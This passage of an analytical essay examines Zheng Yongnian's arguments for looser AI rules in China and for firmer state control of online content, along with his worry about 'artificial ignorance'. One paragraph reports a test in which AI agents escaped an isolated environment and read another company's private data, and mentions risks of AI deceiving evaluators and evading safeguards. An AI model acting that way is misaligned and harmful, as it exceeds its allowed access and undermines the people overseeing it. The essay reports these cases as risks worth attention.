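Chinese companies soon began releasing their models openly, as Zheng wanted. In a Financial Times column in late 2025, Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who also runs an AI company, wrote that open release was becoming the norm in China. Baidu, Zhipu, Moonshot AI and Meituan all let users download their leading models. *Open-source AI Path to Inclusiveness* (Yu, 2025), an article in China's official science newspaper, describes "open sharing" as part of the national strategy.

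They did this without any law that required it, which leaves the purpose of a national policy unclear. If Zheng means money and encouragement, the policy fits well with lighter regulation. If he means an obligation, he is proposing a new and fairly severe restriction on how companies may sell their products. Regulators would also lose some control, because they can order a company to withdraw a chatbot but can't recall a model from everyone who has downloaded it.

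He identified two problems with data. American companies, he wrote, draw on data from all over the world, while China's plentiful data is "isolated" by the limited openness of its internet. Companies, government departments and regions in China also find it hard to combine their data. The first problem comes from censorship, and Jia and colleagues are unusually direct in suggesting that China relax its internet "firewall" so that open-source communities can build public training datasets from global data. This would probably help, although Chinese laboratories already train on a good deal of foreign text. But it is among the changes Beijing is least likely to make, because the firewall serves political control.

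The second problem is that ministries and provinces keep their data to themselves out of habit and self-interest. This has little to do with over-regulation, and lighter AI rules won't make them share data. Somebody has to set common standards and order reluctant offices to comply, so this part of Zheng's programme needs a more active state.

### Chips and the models of 2026

Zheng himself points out the largest gap in the argument. He wrote in February 2025 that China still could not make advanced semiconductors. A quicker filing procedure will not much help a laboratory that can't get enough chips to train its next model.

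America restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022. The Carnegie Endowment judges that the early effect was modest, because Chinese companies had stockpiled chips and Nvidia designed new ones that complied with the rules. By 2025 the shortage looked more serious, and Carnegie thought it might be delaying DeepSeek's next model. In state media, Chen and Gu write that China has kept the initiative in AI through self-reliance in chips, but they give no production figures that would show whether this is true.

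China's progress in 2026 does not settle whether it regulates AI too much either. The best open-weight models are now Chinese, including the very large Kimi K3, but they trail the strongest American models by some months. People who think the rules are light can point to the quality of these models. Zheng could point to the remaining gap, but a shortage of chips or money would produce the same gap. Model quality is also a poor measure of the burden of regulation, since the review applies when a company offers a service to the public.

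Zheng worried mainly that supervision stops technology from becoming economic activity. Chen and Gu report that more than 30 percent of China's larger manufacturers have adopted AI. This suggests that supervision isn't blocking AI, though factories mostly use it internally, where the Interim Measures do not apply. Better evidence would be how many months companies wait for approval, or which products they drop because of it, but neither Zheng nor Jia and colleagues provide any.

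### The argument in late 2025

Zheng returned to the subject on 6 November 2025 in a front-page article for the central state newspaper Economic Daily (reprinted in IPP 2026). He still described over-regulation in "many fields", where some high-tech businesses could not start because policy had not caught up. He was milder about AI, writing that China was producing a great deal of original technology in AI, biomedicine and the internet, but that some of it could not reach the market because supervision was not scientific enough (监管不够科学). He called for "moderate" supervision, with red lines on the environment and labour rights.

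In the front-page article, Zheng no longer calls for learning from American deregulation or claims that over-regulation drives talent to the United States. When he mentions technologies that end up abroad, he now blames a lack of finance. This may be less because he changed his mind than because a front-page article in that newspaper requires more tact than an interview with a Hong Kong paper. But the complaint that regulation is "not scientific enough" is also easier to defend than the complaint that there is "too much", because a badly designed rule can be a burden even where regulation is modest overall.

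Zheng also proposed special innovation zones in cities such as Beijing, Shenzhen and Hangzhou, each with full authority over a package of policies, because reforms that pass through many ministries tend to become fragmented. Successful measures could then spread to other places. Zheng does not say whether a zone could change the review of generative AI, and an online service is hard to confine to one city. If the central government allowed such a change, officials could at least compare how quickly companies launched products inside and outside the zone, and what went wrong with them.

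## What Zheng wants governments to regulate more firmly

Within weeks of telling the South China Morning Post that China should loosen its rules, Zheng published an academic article asking governments to supervise the internet much more closely. *人工智能时代的社会秩序* ("Social order in the age of AI") (Zheng, 2025) appeared in the April issue of the *Bulletin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences*. It is an essay with no data of its own, and Zheng presents it as a first discussion of a complicated problem. He fears that AI is making most people less able to think.

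### Artificial ignorance

He calls this 人工智残, or "artificial ignorance" in the English abstract. The Chinese is a harsher pun, replacing the last character of the word for AI (人工智能) with one that means "maimed". He defines it as the damage people do to their own intellect through widespread and unrestrained use of AI-related tools, above all social media. The term covers both a student who lets ChatGPT write an essay and someone who passively scrolls through a feed that an algorithm has chosen.

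Zheng thinks AI harms people's intellect more as it becomes easier to get and more widely used, the reverse of the usual worry that those without access to a new technology will fall behind. He therefore expects unequal intelligence to become a worse problem than unequal jobs or incomes, with AI truly helping a tiny minority and causing artificial ignorance in everyone else.

In *Technological Empowerment*, his book from the age of blogs, Zheng concluded that the internet empowered both government and social groups. He now says that view needs correcting. AI gives people more power than the early internet did, but it distributes that power very unevenly among states, companies and individuals, and most countries cannot build it.

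In the article he described artificial ignorance as still taking shape, but in June 2026 he told Greater Bay Area Review, a Chinese commentary outlet, that it was already happening. He said that people write more and talk less, and that many can no longer finish a long article without asking AI for a summary. He worries most about children who rely on AI from the start, because AI may replace their own intelligence before it has formed.

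These are one man's impressions, and people have long complained about the young. Some better evidence comes from a field experiment with nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues found that students who had practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot scored 17 percent lower on a later exam taken without it than students who had never had one. A version that gave hints instead of full answers largely avoided the harm. This supports Zheng's fear about learning, but it also suggests that the tool's design matters more than how often people use it.

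### Shepherd, sheepdog and flock

Zheng traces artificial ignorance to four features of how AI is organised:

- **Concentrated capability.** A few companies in a few countries hold most of the technology, and even within America and China it clusters in a handful of regions.
- **Centralised control.** Governments and large platforms decide how people may use AI. Fear of other countries strengthens this, as does the fact that national networks connect through only a few gateways.
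- **Monopolised commercial use.** Here he mainly means influencers, who capture most of the attention online and will sell any belief or rumour that has a market.
- **Scattered users.** Ordinary people seem connected but rarely communicate properly, which leaves them isolated and easy to lead.

The influencers are a surprising item on a list of AI's technical features, because they dominated social media well before generative AI. Much of the article is about social media rather than AI.

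Zheng also criticizes how the United States handles concentration in the technology industry. Governments used to break up monopolies, but he thinks this doesn't suit companies whose products depend on one large network. He says that since the Microsoft case, regulators have instead asked technology companies to open up their systems, and the companies have only grown larger. He expects Trump's deregulation to concentrate the industry further because the United States has no effective antitrust remedy and no federal system of AI regulation.

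Zheng returned to the problem in June 2026 in *AI时代，我们正经历前所未有的人文危机* (Zheng, 2026). He argues that earlier antitrust campaigns relied on a large middle class, strong unions, a watchful press and politicians who were fairly independent of capital, all of which have weakened. He admits that nobody yet knows how to apply antitrust to AI. Breaking up an integrated system might paralyse it, and forcing it open might draw in even more users.

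Deregulation may well concentrate the American industry, as Zheng predicts, but the link is weaker than he suggests. Rules can also protect large companies, since small firms find it harder to pay for lawyers and tests. The cost of chips and data centres would keep the number of leading laboratories small under almost any rules. His argument is also hard to reconcile with his advice to Beijing that spring, when he treated American deregulation as a reason for China to relax its own rules. By his reasoning, that might concentrate the Chinese industry too.

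Jiang Yuhao, a colleague of Zheng's at the Institute of Public Policy, shares his worry about a few giants but proposes a quite different remedy. In 文化纵横's *特朗普用“超级智能”取代“人工智能”, 难掩AI发展最尴尬的三个真相* (2026), Jiang wants to let more companies, researchers and front-line workers shape the technology through open source, shared platforms and public support. This addresses concentration more directly than Zheng's remedies, because policing what people post doesn't change who owns AI.

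Zheng describes the society that results as one of shepherds, sheepdogs and sheep. Rulers appear as herdsmen in the Bible and in the *Guanzi*, an ancient Chinese text on government, where the idea implies a duty to treat the people well. In Zheng's version, AI is the sheepdog, and social media users are a "talking flock" who can all express opinions but mostly follow one another. He doesn't quite say who the shepherds are, but his example is Elon Musk, whose company owns about two-thirds of all working satellites, which gives one man control of a kind of public power.

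He argues that AI can play the sheepdog because it is improving quickly, because people, including intellectuals, are dulling their own minds, and because it destroys old institutions faster than anyone builds new ones. He also says that AI-driven social media has largely killed the traditional form of American democracy. This is an exaggeration, since American voters had voted the governing party out of the White House only five months earlier.

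He then asks whether the sheepdog might one day become the shepherd. He leaves the question unanswered, and the article comes no closer to the fear that people could lose control of advanced AI systems. He said little more about this fear in later remarks. In June 2026 he called AI a "man-made God", but he meant that it shapes how people see themselves. Three months later he called it a "technological Leviathan" that might tame its makers, as Zhu, He and Fang (2026) reported for Zhejiang Daily in *要推动AI技术进步，也要探索人文方向*. His examples were people hooked on AI content or letting AI think for them. He also complained that the world talks mostly about safety, which only means that nothing goes wrong, when what the world needs is a direction.

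Other Chinese writers now treat loss of control as a practical matter. The legal scholar Zheng Youde (2026), in *防范AI“失控”，中美如何合作*, describes an internal OpenAI test in which AI agents broke out of their isolated environment and read private data on another company's systems. He also reports that the newest version of China's AI safety framework lists deceiving evaluators and evading safeguards among the risks to watch. Zheng Yongnian's four remedies would do little about these risks. Some scholars are more sceptical. *中國人工智能立法*, a June 2026 essay in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, counts loss of control among the public anxieties that should not drive legislation. Zheng Yongnian has not made that argument either, and has mostly written about what AI does to people when it works as intended.

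### What governments should do

Zheng's first remedy is for governments to accept responsibility for order online. He draws on the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who argued in 1651 that only a strong state, which he called Leviathan, could rescue people from anarchy. Zheng says liberal thinkers such as Locke could ask how to make the state less despotic only after someone had established order. He thinks the virtual world may have to go through the same stages, with a Leviathan first and democracy later.

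Zheng divides the problems governments would have to deal with into safety and security. Safety concerns the technology itself, including malfunctions and the growing mass of AI-generated information. Security concerns harm from its use, such as hatred, violence and distrust between groups or countries. Earlier in the article he draws the line differently, putting misuse under safety and limiting security to threats between states. The later distinction is more useful, because an engineer can fix a faulty model but can't do much about a user who wants to deceive people. In either case he wants laws that define irrational speech, hate speech and online violence, and stricter enforcement of existing laws.

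Zheng also wants governments to make platforms review content, promptly remove irrational posts and punish users who spread the worst of them, and to reward the platforms that do this well. He doubts that platforms would do it unprompted, because they profit from attention. He cites the abuse of women on a South Korean platform as something self-regulation will never stop. He concedes that governments also make mistakes, but considers them far more public-spirited than platforms or influencers.

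The third remedy is surveillance, with governments and platforms using big data and AI to track irrational speech in real time and stop it from spreading. The fourth is education. Public campaigns and workshops could teach people to judge what they read, but in the long run he wants radical reform of school systems that have not adapted to AI. He has since suggested that machines handle data and experience while people keep questions of meaning, morality and beauty.

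Only this last remedy deals directly with artificial ignorance. Deleting hateful posts may make the internet calmer, but it won't teach anyone to think, and pupils can lose the habit of thinking by relying on even a polite chatbot. Zheng seems to have moved closer to addressing this problem in September 2026, when he told Zhejiang Daily that families are too weak to restrain AI and that voluntary restraint across society would fail, so national law must set the minimum. He did not say what such a law should contain.

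### Who decides what is irrational

A government with the power to remove "irrational" speech can remove criticism of itself. Hate speech is hard to define, and irrationality is much harder, since most political opinions look irrational to somebody. Zheng's list of online hatreds includes hatred of officials, along with hatred of the rich, of other religions and of foreigners, so an angry post about a corrupt mayor could easily fall under it.

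Zheng warns governments against "selective supervision" (选择性监管), by which he means policing some extreme views and tolerating others. Every government has its leanings, he writes, but one that enforces selectively will feed extremism. He argues that governments have to protect free speech while monitoring extreme speech, and judge rationally which is which.

This warning is sensible, but Zheng proposes no independent court or regulator, no right of appeal, and no duty to publish removal decisions. The government he asks to restrain itself would therefore also judge whether it had done so. His historical argument doesn't solve this problem, because he doesn't indicate when the online Leviathan should begin to democratise.

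Chinese practice already gives grounds for this objection. In September 2025 the CAC began a two-month campaign against posts that stir up negative emotions. It targeted incitement to violence, but also claims that hard work is pointless. Some of those claims may be poorly reasoned, but they are ordinary social comment, and leaving them up would help officials understand why young people are discouraged.

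The warning about selective enforcement can also be read as a criticism of Beijing. Zheng complains of "commercial patriotism" and "commercial nationalism", in which influencers make money by stirring up hostility toward foreigners. Even-handed enforcement would have to apply to these influencers as well as to the government's critics. If Zheng did mean to criticize Beijing, he had good reason to do so in general terms, since he was writing in a state academy's journal.

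He also has a stake in free discussion. In his essay on the middle technology trap, he argues that basic research needs a "free market of ideas" as well as talented people. Subjects such as public health, economics and AI are discussed both by scientists and on social media, which makes it hard for a government to police social media while protecting scientific debate.

### Values in Chinese AI

Zheng also complains about the material AI models learn from. In the September 2025 interview that Sinification republished, he said that models depend on what people feed them, and that the best research is in English, even when Chinese scientists write it. He added that Chinese social science mostly applies Western theories to Chinese facts. In his view, a Chinese model trained on this material will explain China in Western terms, which he called a kind of intellectual colonisation. He therefore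 sees little difference between DeepSeek and ChatGPT as producers of knowledge.

Zheng wants Chinese scholars to develop better theories of their own without rejecting the West, and he recommends Western research methods. His model is Fei Xiaotong, an anthropologist who used those methods to study Chinese village life in the 1930s. Zheng is scathing about colleagues who claim to have built an independent knowledge system after replacing "Western" with "Chinese" in a book's title.

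The state can already change what a model says about politics. DeepSeek's chatbot follows the official line on Taiwan, whatever its training data contained. Zheng is worried about the less visible influence of the concepts a model uses to answer questions about the family, the market or the state. He suggests, for example, that "civil society" implies an opposition to the government that doesn't fit China. Filtering forbidden topics won't produce alternative concepts, so he is right to look to scholarship for them. But he offers no test of how Western a model's answers are, and scholars disagree about whether to pursue distinctively Chinese theories. Sinification notes that the economist Zhang Weiying attributes the wish for such theories to a "resentment complex".

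This fits well with lighter regulation as long as it remains a programme of research and publishing. If officials turned it into a required share of Chinese material in training data, developers would have another rule to follow. It is also in tension with his enthusiasm for open source, because he expects open release to make Chinese and American models produce increasingly similar content.

### Looser and firmer at once

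Zheng evidently thinks his calls for lighter and firmer regulation are compatible. CGTN's *Balancing innovation with safety in the digital age* (2026) reports him as saying that openness fuels AI development but needs rigorous security to balance it. The natural way to reconcile them is to loosen the rules on building and selling AI, and tighten those on platforms and on how people use AI.

But selling a chatbot means putting it into use. In the September 2025 interview, Zheng asked for looser rules on "getting technologies into application", the stage that the Interim Measures govern. The Measures mostly regulate services offered to the public and the content they produce, and Zheng also wants governments to regulate online content firmly. Three hypothetical cases show how far these two positions can be reconciled.

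A start-up that has finished a chatbot for small exporters could run out of money while it waits for approval. Zheng would presumably want the chatbot on the market. Regulators could promise a decision by a fixed date, or allow a limited launch during the review, without weakening any rule on content. But much of the review consists of content tests, including those for blocked keywords and for questions a model must refuse. If Zheng wants to keep those tests, he can support a faster review but not a much less demanding one.

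A video platform's recommendation system might keep promoting clips that blame foreigners for a local crime, because viewers watch them to the end. The two demands are easy to reconcile in this case, since the government can make the platform stop promoting the clips without restricting anyone's freedom to build a model. If people made the clips themselves, the Interim Measures hardly apply. The remaining risk is in how officials enforce the rules. Companies such as ByteDance and Tencent run China's big platforms and also develop AI, so a sudden campaign against platforms could frighten the investors Zheng wants to reassure.

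The hardest case is a chatbot that wrongly tells users that their city has cancelled an election to the local people's congress. Zheng has taken false political information seriously since at least 2024, when he discussed AI content that misleads voters in an interview with Geopolitechs. By his later definitions, an unintended error by the model is a safety problem, while a user who has it write a thousand such messages creates a security problem. He wants the government to act on both. But his rules for platforms concern posts by other people, whereas a chatbot's developer supplies the words itself. The Interim Measures therefore hold the provider responsible as a producer of content, so firmer rules on false content would fall on the same company that looser rules are meant to help. They would also let the regulator decide what counts as false, which matters a great deal if the chatbot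 says something accurate that officials dislike.

In September 2026, Zheng suggested a different dividing line, based on what AI is used for. He told Zhejiang Daily that AI should go first into dangerous and exhausting work, such as coal mining, disaster assessment and repairs at height. He said there is still far too little AI in such work, while people overuse it in places where it doesn't belong. This distinction makes his position more coherent, since adopting AI faster in mines doesn't affect anyone's ability to think. But the Interim Measures already exempt mining companies that use AI internally. They do cover consumer chatbots, and Zheng still wants those both to reach the market faster and to be controlled more closely.
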